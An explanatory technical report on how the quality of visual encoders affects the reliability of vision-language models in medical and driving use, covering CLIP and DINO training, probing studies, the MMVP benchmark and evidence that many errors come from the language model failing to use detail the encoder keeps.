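# Visual encoder quality and the reliability of vision-language models in high-stakes use

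## How does a vision-language model turn an image into an answer?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can answer "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" from a photograph of a street, or describe what a medical scan shows. Most of these systems combine two neural networks. A visual encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called features, and a language model uses those features and the question to write the answer. Engineers increasingly build these models into medical tools and automated driving systems, where a wrong answer can hurt someone.

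In this design the language model never receives the pixels. All its information about the image comes through the encoder, so a mediocre encoder could plausibly make the whole system untrustworthy, however good the language model is. This reasoning is logically sound, but how much it explains about real failures is much less clear and depends on the details of how the system is built.

### From pixels to words

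Most open vision-language models have the same three parts (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*). An encoder extracts features from the image, a connector (also called a projector) converts them into inputs the language model can process, and the language model produces the answer. LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*) is old for this field but simple enough to follow by hand. Its encoder is the image half of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model, and accepts only images of 336 by 336 pixels.

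Suppose the street photograph comes from a dashboard camera and measures 1920 by 1080 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 first pads the image to a square and shrinks it to 336 by 336, as *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes. That divides every length by about 5.7, so a distant pedestrian 60 pixels tall becomes between 10 and 11 pixels tall. Most of the pedestrian's detail is therefore lost before the encoder runs.

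The encoder itself is a Vision Transformer, the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into square patches. An image of height H and width W, with patches P pixels on a side, gives

$$N = \frac{H}{P} \times \frac{W}{P} = \frac{336}{14} \times \frac{336}{14} = 24 \times 24 = 576$$

patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels in three colours, or 588 numbers, and a linear map turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position, then passes the whole sequence through 24 layers of self-attention, an operation that lets every patch vector take in information from every other. What comes out is still one vector per patch, but each now reflects its surroundings as well as its own pixels.

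The connector then converts the encoder's features into vectors the language model can use. In the first LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), it was a single matrix multiplication, H = W·Z, where Z is the encoder's features and W is learned in training. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers. In its larger version, the connector converts each vector from 1,024 numbers to 5,120, the length of the language model's word vectors, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). The 576 resulting vectors are the visual tokens. Liu and colleagues trained the connector on 558,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the model on a further 665,000 examples of instructions and answers.

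The language model receives the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and writes its answer a token at a time (a token of text is a word or part of one). Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, explains that the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the text so far and on the visual tokens:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid q, v) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(a_k \mid v, q, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

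where v stands for the visual tokens, q for the question and each numbered a for one of the answer's K tokens. For the pedestrian question one step is enough, and Theodoridis and colleagues simply took the most probable next token as the answer. Nothing in the formula forces that probability to depend much on v. A language model can produce a fluent "yes" from the wording of the question alone.

Later models keep the layout and change the numbers. Gemma 3, an open Google model, cuts an 896-pixel square into 4,096 patches and then averages them in blocks down to 256 visual tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out, so that each token covers 56 by 56 pixels. Averaging blurs the differences between neighbouring patches. There are gentler ways to shorten the sequence: the model in *GroundAnything* (2026) joins each two-by-two block end to end, four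 vectors of 1,024 numbers becoming one of 4,096, and leaves it to the connector to decide what to keep. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes encoders with a limit that can be set anywhere from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image. (One model in that family, with 12 billion parameters, has no separate encoder at all.)

The encoder is often a very small part of the model. In *Kimi K3*, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it has 401 million of 2.8 trillion parameters, about one in 7,000. In the largest Gemma 4 model, it has 550 million of 31 billion. The share is larger in models small enough to run inside a car. It is about a seventh in the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL that Theodoridis and colleagues tested. An encoder's parameter count is poor evidence of what its features contain, so it helps to know what the encoder was trained to do.

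### Two ways to train an encoder

The dominant method matches images to captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP this way on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs. One network turns each image into a vector, and another does the same for each caption. Training pulls the two vectors of each true pair together and pushes apart those of the roughly 1.07 billion wrong combinations.

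Write x for an image's vector and y for a caption's, both scaled to length 1, so that the product x·y measures how well they match. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, give the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

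The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i from all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for caption i. The number t, also learned, sets how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in how well images and captions match. The loss approaches zero only as both probabilities approach 1 for every pair.

Zhai and colleagues' own model, SigLIP, replaces this contest with separate yes-or-no decisions. For every image i and caption j, it estimates the probability that the two belong together, using

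$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

where z is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, and b is a learned offset that allows for the great surplus of wrong pairs. The change saves memory and works better in batches below about 16,000. Its successor, SigLIP 2, trained on more than 40 billion pairs, as Siméoni, Vo and colleagues note in *DINOv3* (2025).

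Under either formula, a feature lowers the loss only if it helps tell an image's own caption from the others, and this matters more for reliability than how the formulas differ. If one street photograph shows a cyclist heading left, another shows the cyclist heading right, and both captions read "a cyclist in town", the loss gives the encoder no reason to keep the direction. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection, arguing that captions only approximate what an image contains and that fine detail may never surface in features learned from them. Some of that detail may still survive, since networks often retain information that the loss doesn't reward. The caption loss also acts on one summary vector per image, whereas a model like LLaVA reads the patch vectors, which the loss shapes only indirectly.

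Oquab and colleagues' alternative dispenses with text. Two copies of the encoder, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image, and each produces a set of scores that a further step turns into probabilities. The student learns to match the teacher by reducing

$$-\sum p_t \log p_s$$

where the two p's are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. A second loss hides some patches from the student and asks it to match the teacher's output at exactly those places, so this method does train the patch vectors directly. The teacher has no training of its own: its weights are a running average of the student's. DINOv2 learned this way from 142 million images, with a short final phase at 518 by 518 pixels because small objects vanish at lower resolutions. DINOv3 extends the recipe to an encoder of seven billion parameters. Siméoni and colleagues report that it roughly equals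 CLIP's descendants at judging whole images and clearly beats them at tasks that need a good feature for every location, such as outlining objects.

Despite that evidence, DINO encoders have not become the standard choice. Their features are not connected to words, so the connector and language model have to build that connection. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by the scores of the vision-language models built on them, and variants of SigLIP 2 fill the top nine places.

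### What "encoder quality" can mean

That result is hard to explain unless quality means more than one thing. The term covers at least three properties: how much detail the features hold, how easily the rest of the model can extract it, and how stable the features stay when the image changes in ways that should not matter.

Researchers usually use a linear probe to test what information an encoder's features contain. They freeze the network, collect its features f for a set of labelled images, and train only a simple classifier on top, z = Wf + b, where W and b are the learned weights and z holds a score for each possible label. If the classifier does well on new images, the features contain the information needed to tell the labels apart, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Siméoni and colleagues use probe accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, to track the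 progress of encoders over the years. Theodoridis and colleagues use probes for narrower questions. They made sets of images in a driving simulator that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present, and trained probes to tell them apart.

A poor probe score is harder to interpret than a good one. The features may contain the fact in a form that no weighted sum can recover, or the researcher may have discarded it while preparing the data. Theodoridis and colleagues average all the patch vectors into one before probing, which erases the layout of the scene, so for questions about left and right they also ran a version that averages each side of the image separately. They state that by "not encoded" they mean not linearly encoded.

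So probes measure a mixture of detail and ease of reading. Comparisons of whole models also mix the two, but they can still be informative. In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), raising the input of one small SigLIP encoder from 224 to 384 pixels lifted the score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, from 31.5 to 44.4. The score on POPE, a test of recognizing whether a named object is in the picture, rose by only 2.5 points. The higher resolution also increased the number of visual tokens from 196 to 576, so the gains can't be attributed to resolution alone. But token count alone doesn't determine the score either, since a larger SigLIP encoder reached 42.1 on TextVQA with 256 tokens, while the small one reached 35.0 with the same number.

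An encoder must balance stability against detail, since one that gave every image the same features would be perfectly stable but useless. Users want an encoder whose features change very little when the image is blurred or the camera shifts slightly, but change substantially when a pedestrian steps into the road, even if the pedestrian alters fewer pixels than the blur or shift does.

### What reliability adds to average accuracy

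Benchmarks mostly report the share of correct answers. If 50 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, a model that always answers "no tumour" is right 95% of the time but misses all 50 tumours. A model that raises 48 false alarms and misses 2 tumours is also right 95% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases, is 50% for the first model and about 95% for the second. However, it still counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad, which a hospital would not do.

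Reliability in high-stakes use therefore means, first of all, few severe errors. It also means consistent answers. If a model gives opposite answers for two frames of the same scene taken a moment apart, at least one is wrong, and the user cannot tell which. Finally, the model's confidence should match its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Otherwise, an operator cannot identify the doubtful cases and pass them to a person. Vo warns that these models can state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which he considers especially serious in high-stakes settings.

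The encoder plausibly affects all of this, including confidence. When an encoder fails to capture a hairline fracture, the features it produces may resemble those of a healthy bone, and they then give the language model no sign that anything is missing.

### The ceiling

The encoder can limit accuracy no matter how good the language model is. If two images get identical features, the connector and the language model receive identical inputs for the same question, so they assign the same probability to each possible answer. When the correct answers for the two images differ, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the model's average accuracy over the pair cannot exceed 50%. More generally, no model can be more accurate than one that always chooses the most likely answer given the features. Exceeding that limit requires new features, for instance from cropping the image and encoding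 the crop. A model at the limit could still express its uncertainty accurately by reporting 50% confidence on such a pair.

The logic seems sound, but it does not show that this ceiling is what limits the systems people use. Different images probably rarely produce exactly the same encoding. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes in 338,688 pixel values and outputs 589,824 numbers, so lack of room does not force it to discard anything. Nearly identical encodings are a more realistic concern, and researchers have collected pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost alike though people easily tell them apart. A language model can in principle amplify a small difference in features, but it may also amplify noise of the same size.

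The larger gap in the argument is that a ceiling limits performance only when performance is close to it. Liu and colleagues' own tests suggest that LLaVA-1.5 was not close to its ceiling, at least on MM-Vet, a benchmark of varied questions about images. Replacing a 224-pixel encoder with the 336-pixel one barely changed the score, which went from 30.8 to 30.3. Keeping the encoder and enlarging the language model from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised the score from 31.1 to 36.1. Part of that gain may reflect better knowledge or better writing rather than better use of the image, but the encoder clearly did not determine the score by itself.

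*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests this more directly, using probes to recover the positions of data points in charts. In all three models studied, the probes recovered the positions from the encoder with 100% accuracy but were less accurate on the language model's layers. Any errors on those charts were therefore not caused by the encoder losing the positions.

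Two different failures can thus produce the same wrong answer. In an encoder bottleneck, the features lack the detail that the answer needs. In an extraction bottleneck, the features contain that detail, but the rest of the model does not use it. The remedy for the first is a sharper or differently trained encoder, and the remedy for the second is to change the connector, the language model or their training. Theodoridis and colleagues make a similar distinction between "perceptual" and "cognitive" failure, but they count a detail lost in the connector as perceptual. This report counts it as an extraction bottleneck because the encoder's features contained the detail.

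It can also be hard to tell which component lost the detail. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) compares the original SigLIP encoder with the copy inside LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model whose training adjusted the copy further. The original did better on all six probing tasks, but the copy was measured after the connector, so either the adjusted encoder or the connector could be at fault. When a probe scores well on the encoder's features but the whole model answers wrongly, that is strong evidence of an extraction bottleneck. A poor score only raises the possibility of an encoder bottleneck, because a more powerful probe might still find the detail.

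## What visual details do encoders lose?

The best-known evidence that encoders lose visual details is a collection of image pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically. Tong and colleagues (2024) built it for *Eyes Wide Shut?* to find out why GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, failed on questions as easy as which way a dog is facing. They suspected the encoder because most open models of the time used CLIP.

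### Pairs that CLIP barely distinguishes

The search rested on a simple principle. If two images look very different but an encoder gives them nearly the same features, the features must be ambiguous for at least one of them. To find such pairs automatically, Tong and colleagues needed a second measure of how different two images look, and they chose DINOv2, which learns without captions. They ran both encoders over ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a set of pictures from the web, and compared images by cosine similarity,

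$$\cos\theta = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

where x and y are the vectors of the two images and θ is the angle between them. They kept a pair if its similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The CLIP vectors of such a pair lie within about 18 degrees of each other, and the DINOv2 vectors lie more than 53 degrees apart. Tong and colleagues call these CLIP-blind pairs.

They then went through the pairs by hand and wrote questions about the differences, such as "Are the butterfly's wings closer to being open or closed?" The benchmark, MMVP (for Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model earns credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that gives the same answer for both images scores zero, even though it is right half the time. For example, in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent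 Visual Reasoning Necessary*, Park, Jung and Kang (2026) prevented the part of one model that writes the answer from accessing the visual tokens. The model still got 50.0% of single questions right, but only 0.7% of pairs.

GPT-4V got 58 of the 150 pairs right (38.7%). LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7%, and only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini beat random guessing. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. That implies they got between 91% and 96% of pairs right, depending on how their mistakes were distributed.

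Tong and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the questions caused the errors. GPT-4V's score changed little, to 40.3% when they swapped the order of the two options and 37.3% when they numbered the options instead of lettering them. They took this stability as further evidence that the encoder was at fault. It does show that sensitivity to format alone doesn't explain the errors, but the score could be equally stable if the encoder were perfect and the language model ignored half of its output.

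These scores are now out of date. Park and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 77.3% of pairs correctly, twice GPT-4V's score, and GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's leading model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, reached 47.3%. Scores also depend heavily on the test setup. Park and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered only 52.3% of single questions correctly, while *Visual-OPSD* (2026) lists 77.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, apparently also on single questions. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on newer tests, GPT-6 Astra matches people at two-dimensional spatial reasoning but trails them at fine-grained discrimination, scoring 86.1 to their 96.5.

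### Which details, and does a larger encoder keep them?

Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 look for common themes in the MMVP questions, and it produced nine:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition (is the flag blowing in the wind?)
- quantity and count
- position and relation to other objects
- colour and appearance
- structural and physical characteristics
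- text
- viewpoint and perspective

Several of these matter directly in high-stakes use. A pedestrian's orientation helps a driver judge whether the person is about to cross.

Tong and colleagues built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, to test encoders without a language model. It has 15 pairs for each of nine themes. A CLIP-type model receives two images and two captions and has to match both correctly. They tested ten models, the largest with five billion parameters, about twelve times the size of the original CLIP. The original averaged 19.3%, and the best model, DFN, averaged 39.3%. They concluded that scaling up helped with only two themes: colour and appearance, where DFN scored 66.7% against the original's 53.3%, and state and condition, where it scored 73.3% against 20.0%.

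That count of two is probably too precise. DFN also raised the viewpoint score from 13.3% to 53.3%. More importantly, each theme has only 15 pairs, so one pair is worth 6.67 points. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting scores on single themes for this reason. When Tong and colleagues switched from the 224-pixel version of CLIP to the 336-pixel one, the colour score fell from 53.3% to 20.0%, or from eight pairs to three. The higher resolution probably didn't make colours that much harder to recognize.

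The average over all 135 pairs is more reliable, and it doubled but stayed below 40%. Some of that improvement may come from how the pairs were chosen. *un²CLIP* (2025) points out that they were selected adversarially against the original CLIP. A different encoder of the same quality would have different blind spots, so it would tend to score higher on these pairs. Still, no model got more than 4 of the 15 orientation pairs right, so scale had clearly not solved every problem.

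### Why caption training lets details go

CLIP's loss rewards only information that helps match an image to its own caption among the 32,768 in a batch, and that takes little information. Fifteen perfectly chosen yes-or-no facts can separate 2¹⁵ = 32,768 items. Real images would need more, because facts never divide them so evenly, but knowing that an image shows a dog on a beach at sunset already rules out nearly every other caption. The direction the dog faces would help only if the batch held a similar picture whose caption gave a different direction, and people seldom write such captions.

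Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, offer an argument that makes the link between captions and similar images more exact. Suppose an image's vector x has d numbers, and take d captions whose vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Stack the caption vectors as the rows of a matrix T. The image's match scores with those captions are then

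$$s = Tx, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = T^{-1}s.$$

The scores determine the vector, so two images with the same score for each of the d captions must have the same vector, however different they look. In real training the caption vectors are not fixed, because both networks learn at once, but Herzog and Wang also derive the images' similarities without assuming that they are.

Crowded scenes are also difficult for encoders, because a single vector has to match the captions of everything in the picture. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) measured how close CLIP's image vectors lie to the names of the objects shown. The more objects an image contains, the further its vector moves from each name. With more than six to eight objects, as on an ordinary street, the vector is no closer to those names than the vector of random noise is.

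Changing the loss helps, as we would expect if the loss is the problem. *un²CLIP* fine-tunes CLIP with feedback from an image generator, which raises the average MMVP-VLM score of several CLIP models. The generator has to draw a dog facing one way or the other, so the direction now affects the loss.

Tong and colleagues tried a different fix, adding DINOv2's features to the language model's input. They first took a weighted sum of the two encoders' features before the connector and retrained LLaVA for each mixture. The last column below shows results on an instruction-following benchmark.

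| DINOv2's share of the features | MMVP, pairs correct (%) | LLaVA benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9 | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 62.5% | 15.0 | 76.4 |
| 75% | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 87.5% | 16.5 | 69.3 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 68.5 |

At its best setting, DINOv2 more than tripled the MMVP score, to 18.7%, but lowered the score on the other benchmark by six points. The MMVP score was still worse than guessing, which suggests that the model often gave the same answer for both images in a pair.

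Their second method avoids most of the trade-off. It gives each encoder its own connector and alternates the two encoders' visual tokens in the sequence, keeping their original spatial order. In the first LLaVA, this raised MMVP from 5.5% to 16.7% with no loss on the LLaVA benchmark, though it doubled the number of visual tokens to 512. With LLaVA-1.5 at 336 pixels, the gain was smaller, from 24.7% to 31.3%, or ten more pairs. The method also used 1,152 visual tokens instead of 576 and lowered the score on reading text in photographs from 61.3 to 58.7.

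DINOv2 also had an unfair advantage here because it had helped select the pairs. A control by Tong and colleagues suggests that this doesn't fully explain the gain. In LLaVA-1.5 at 224 pixels, adding DINOv2 gained five pairs over the standard model, and adding MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, gained four. Gains this small show little more than that caption-free features help slightly. Experiments that replace the whole encoder, on benchmarks that neither encoder helped to choose, better show how much the choice of encoder matters.

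### The pedestrian at 50 metres

No change to the loss can bring back details that disappear when the image is shrunk. A camera's focal length in pixels, f, follows from the width of its image and its field of view. For an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view,

$$f = \frac{1920/2}{\tan 45^\circ} = 960 \text{ pixels}.$$

An object of height H at distance Z is then f × H/Z pixels tall. For a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres,

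$$h = 960 \times \frac{1.7}{50} \approx 33 \text{ pixels},$$

which is between two and three 14-pixel patches. If the pedestrian is half a metre wide, the width is about 10 pixels. A car at 50 km/h covers those 50 metres in 3.6 seconds.

When the image is shrunk to 336 pixels wide, the pedestrian is less than 6 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide, and takes up perhaps 10 of the 196 pixels in a patch. The other 186 show road, cars or buildings, and a single feature vector initially represents the whole patch. A good encoder might still register something upright, but it could hardly tell which way the person is facing. A pedestrian is taller than one patch out to about 117 metres at full resolution, but only out to about 20 metres after shrinking. Theodoridis and colleagues found in their driving simulator that even simple facts become much harder to read from the features of small models as distance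 grows.

Low resolution and caption training are separate problems, so fixing one may not fix the other. Raising the first LLaVA's input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels increased its MMVP score only from 5.5% to 6.0%, probably because most of the objects in the benchmark's questions are already large in the image.

Engineers have two main ways to avoid discarding pixels. In tiling, which the InternVL family of open models uses, the system cuts the image into squares that fit the encoder, encodes each one separately and usually adds a shrunken copy of the whole image for context. In native-resolution encoding, the encoder accepts images of any shape and produces more patches for larger ones. For the dashboard image, which is 1,080 pixels high and needs a little padding, the number of 14-pixel patches under each method would be roughly as follows.

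| Method | Height of the pedestrian | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink to 336 pixels | under 6 pixels | 576 |
| 24 tiles of 336 pixels, plus an overview | 33 pixels | 14,400 |
| Native resolution | 33 pixels | 10,764 |
| Native resolution, each 2 × 2 block merged | 33 pixels | 2,691 |

The encoder also needs more computation. With 19 times as many patches, self-attention involves about 350 times as many interactions between patches, unless the encoder restricts them. Tiling does this by letting patches interact only within their own tile, but it splits a pedestrian who is on the border between two tiles. Merging blocks of four patches reduces the number of tokens the language model receives but does not reduce the encoder's computation.

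A car has to repeat this computation many times a second, so designers cap the number of tokens. Even at Gemma 4's highest setting, 1,120 tokens, each token would cover about 43 by 43 pixels of the dashboard image, which is taller than the pedestrian. Some recent models learn to use fewer tokens on plain regions such as sky, but they could also do this for a distant person on an empty road, because that region is nearly plain too.

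A third remedy is to use features from earlier encoder layers as well as the last. The training loss shapes the last layer most directly, and earlier layers may keep local detail that the last one blurs. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL therefore adds features from several layers to the visual tokens inside the language model, a technique called DeepStack. This requires extra connectors but doesn't lengthen the token sequence. It can't recover detail missing from the image the encoder receives.

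### Do the encoder's errors cause the model's errors?

Encoders can lose details that matter, and at low resolution they certainly do. Tong and colleagues go further and claim that this explains why whole models fail, because CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the models built on it. Their main evidence is that CLIP's scores across the nine themes correlate with those of two complete models that use it, at 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP.

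But Google's Bard and Gemini, closed models whose encoders are not public, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72. Those encoders may also have learned from captions and had the same gaps, but some themes may be harder for any system, and that alone would produce a correlation. GPT-4V's correlation was only 0.31. These differences are weak evidence anyway, because with nine data points the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

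A better test is to keep the encoder and change everything else, and Tong and colleagues' results include one. The first LLaVA scored 6.0% on MMVP and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, both with CLIP at 336 pixels. The newer model had a different connector, a different version of the language model and more training data, up from 158,000 instruction examples to 665,000. The gain of almost 19 points is larger than any from adding DINOv2. I would not call 24.7% a good score, but CLIP's features evidently weren't what limited the first LLaVA to 6%.

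*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) turned MMVP into a caption-matching task, which CLIP can perform, and compared CLIP with three vision-language models that use its encoder with the weights frozen. CLIP matched 14.0% of the pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B matched 36.0% and the best of the three, LLaMA-3-V-8B, matched 50.0%. On What'sUp, a test whose photographs differ only in how two objects are arranged, CLIP got 1.9% of one set of left-or-right pairs correct and LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2%. LLaVA-1.5's extra training data does not explain this gap by itself, since fine-tuning CLIP on that data left its score at 1.9%.

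The difference between CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 comes mostly from the features they use. CLIP relies on its summary vector, while LLaVA-1.5 relies on the patch vectors. Tong and colleagues also compared summary vectors when they searched for CLIP-blind pairs. When Li and colleagues retrained a version of LLaVA-1.5 to read only the summary vector, its score on the same left-or-right pairs fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. Two images can therefore have nearly identical summary vectors and still differ plainly in the patch vectors that the language model receives.

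High similarity between two images is also weaker evidence of an encoder fault than it seems. Herzog and Wang sorted photographs of cats and dogs by image similarity alone, and DINOv2 did worse than CLIP, with a retrieval score of 81.8 against 87.1. The lower score doesn't mean that DINOv2 can't tell a cat from a dog, because two pictures can share a background, a pose and a style, and an encoder that represents all of these will reasonably place them close together.

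LLaMA-3-V-8B's score of 50.0% on MMVP gives a rough bound on how many of the pairs are beyond CLIP's encoder. If the model could answer some pairs and guessed on the rest, with a 25% chance of getting each of those right, it could answer about a third of all pairs. The patch vectors therefore contained the necessary detail for at least that third. For the other two thirds, the score doesn't show whether the encoder lost the detail or the model failed to extract it, though several probing studies attribute much of the failure to the language model.

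## Is the missing detail absent, or present and unused?

One way to find out is to give the same task to an encoder alone and to a complete model built on it. If the encoder alone succeeds where the complete model fails, the model has an extraction bottleneck. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison, and its results are probably the best evidence against blaming the encoder.

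### The same encoder, alone and inside a model

Fu and colleagues used four encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a Vision Transformer trained to label ImageNet photographs. They tested each on its own and inside a complete model with the language model Vicuna. Training the complete models did not change the encoders' weights, so both tests used the same features.

The six tasks require careful looking but little knowledge. Three of them show a marked point in one picture and ask which of four points in a second picture, labelled A to D, corresponds to it. The match may be the same spot in a scene photographed from another angle, the same part of a different animal, or a part with the same function, such as a handle. The other tasks ask which of two objects is nearer the camera, which of two paintings matches the style of a third, and which of three or four pictures shows a different object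 from the rest.

Fu and colleagues tested an encoder alone on the matching tasks by using cosine similarity to compare its features at the marked points, then choosing the option closest to the reference. They also compared features directly for the style and odd-one-out tasks. Only the distance task needed an additional trained network, which turned the features into a depth map. They gave the complete models all six tasks as multiple-choice questions.

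The table shows the results as percentages, averaged over the four encoders. For the last column, Fu and colleagues gave the complete models a blank image.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same spot in a scene | 25.0 | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Same part of an object | 25.0 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Part with the same function | 25.0 | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
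| Nearer object | 50.0 | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Same art style | 50.0 | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| Odd one out | 32.5 | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 |

The complete models did worse on every task, by 15 to 45 points. (Fu and colleagues report the smallest drop as 21.7 points, on the distance task, but their figures show smaller drops for matching parts and functions.) Replacing a blank image with the real one raised the average by at most seven points on any task.

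DINOv2's performance fell furthest. Alone, it found the same spot in a scene 81.9% of the time, but the model built on it did so only 17.0% of the time. It was the best of the four encoders on five tasks but produced the best complete model on none. Rankings based on complete models therefore partly measure how easily a language model can use an encoder's features, which helps explain why SigLIP 2 variants lead them even though DINO encoders have better local features.

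The comparison is not quite even, because Fu and colleagues supplied the positions of the marked points and the rule for comparing them when they tested the encoders. The complete model had to find the red circles, read the letters beside them and work out what to compare. It also received the pictures stitched into a single image. On the odd-one-out task, Fu and colleagues tried three other models that accept several images at once, and the best, Qwen-VL, reached 43.0%. That is better than guessing but below the 48.2% that the weakest of the four encoders scored on its own.

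### Tracing the loss to the language model

Fu and colleagues then looked for the stage at which the models went wrong. They first repeated the direct comparisons on features taken after the connector and after each layer of the language model. The connector had not destroyed the detail, because accuracy generally held up throughout, apart from sharp falls in the last layer on some tasks.

Next they checked whether the wording of the questions was the problem. They added up to ten trainable vectors to each question and tuned them on 1,000 examples of the task, but this barely helped. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million weights in each component. Tuning the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks, though the gain on the odd-one-out task was less notable.

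Tuning the language model also reduced its habit of favouring certain letters. Fu and colleagues measured this habit with the total variation distance,

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

where p(a) is the share of the model's answers that are a, and q(a) is the share of questions for which a is correct. It is 0 if the shares match exactly and 1 if they don't overlap at all. On the function-matching task it started at 0.52. It was 0.59 after tuning the encoder, 0.39 after tuning the connector and 0.19 after tuning the language model.

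A large gain from tuning one component shows where a repair is easiest, but the fault may lie elsewhere. For example, a language model could learn to work around a poor connector. But the features stayed usable deep inside the language model, so I think an extraction bottleneck is the right diagnosis for most of these tasks. The diagnosis is less clear for the task of matching functions, because the encoders alone scored only eight points above guessing. Fu and colleagues say that encoders still need improvement and that people judge three-dimensional shape better than encoders do.

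These are also early models. Vicuna dates from 2023, and the size of the gap says little about the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Circles, lines and labels

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested four leading models of the time on seven tasks with simple drawings, such as counting overlapping circles. The models averaged 58% accuracy. To find out why, the researchers trained probes on the encoders of two small open models for two of the tasks: telling whether two circles overlap or touch, and telling whether two lines in a chart cross zero, one or two times.

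Each probe is a linear classifier trained on the average of each image's patch vectors. The percentages below compare the probes with the complete models.

| Model and encoder | Task | Probe on the encoder | Complete model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, CLIP | Line crossings | 99.47 | 33.14 |
| Phi-3.5, CLIP | Two circles | 99.82 | 73.21 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, SigLIP | Line crossings | 100 | 37.78 |
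| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, SigLIP | Two circles | 100 | 83.63 |

The lowest probe score was 99.47%, or five errors in 945 test images. On the same task, Phi-3.5 did no better than guessing. Probes placed after the connector scored at least 99.58%, so the information also reached the language models.

The probes had an advantage, though, because they were trained on 4,410 labelled charts and 8,880 labelled pairs of circles, while the complete models were tested without any training on these tasks. A further experiment by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggests that such training matters a great deal. A probe trained on circles that almost touched or barely overlapped classified the easier cases perfectly, but one trained only on the easier cases did badly on the close ones, although the features were the same.

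A language model may be like that second probe. It has presumably learned what "overlap" means mostly from pictures where the answer is obvious, so it could fail on close cases even with perfect features and no special defect. More training on close cases would then be the remedy. A larger language model may also help. Across all seven tasks, LLaVA-OneVision's average rose from 18.8% with half a billion parameters to 45.9% with 72 billion, and both versions use the same type of encoder.

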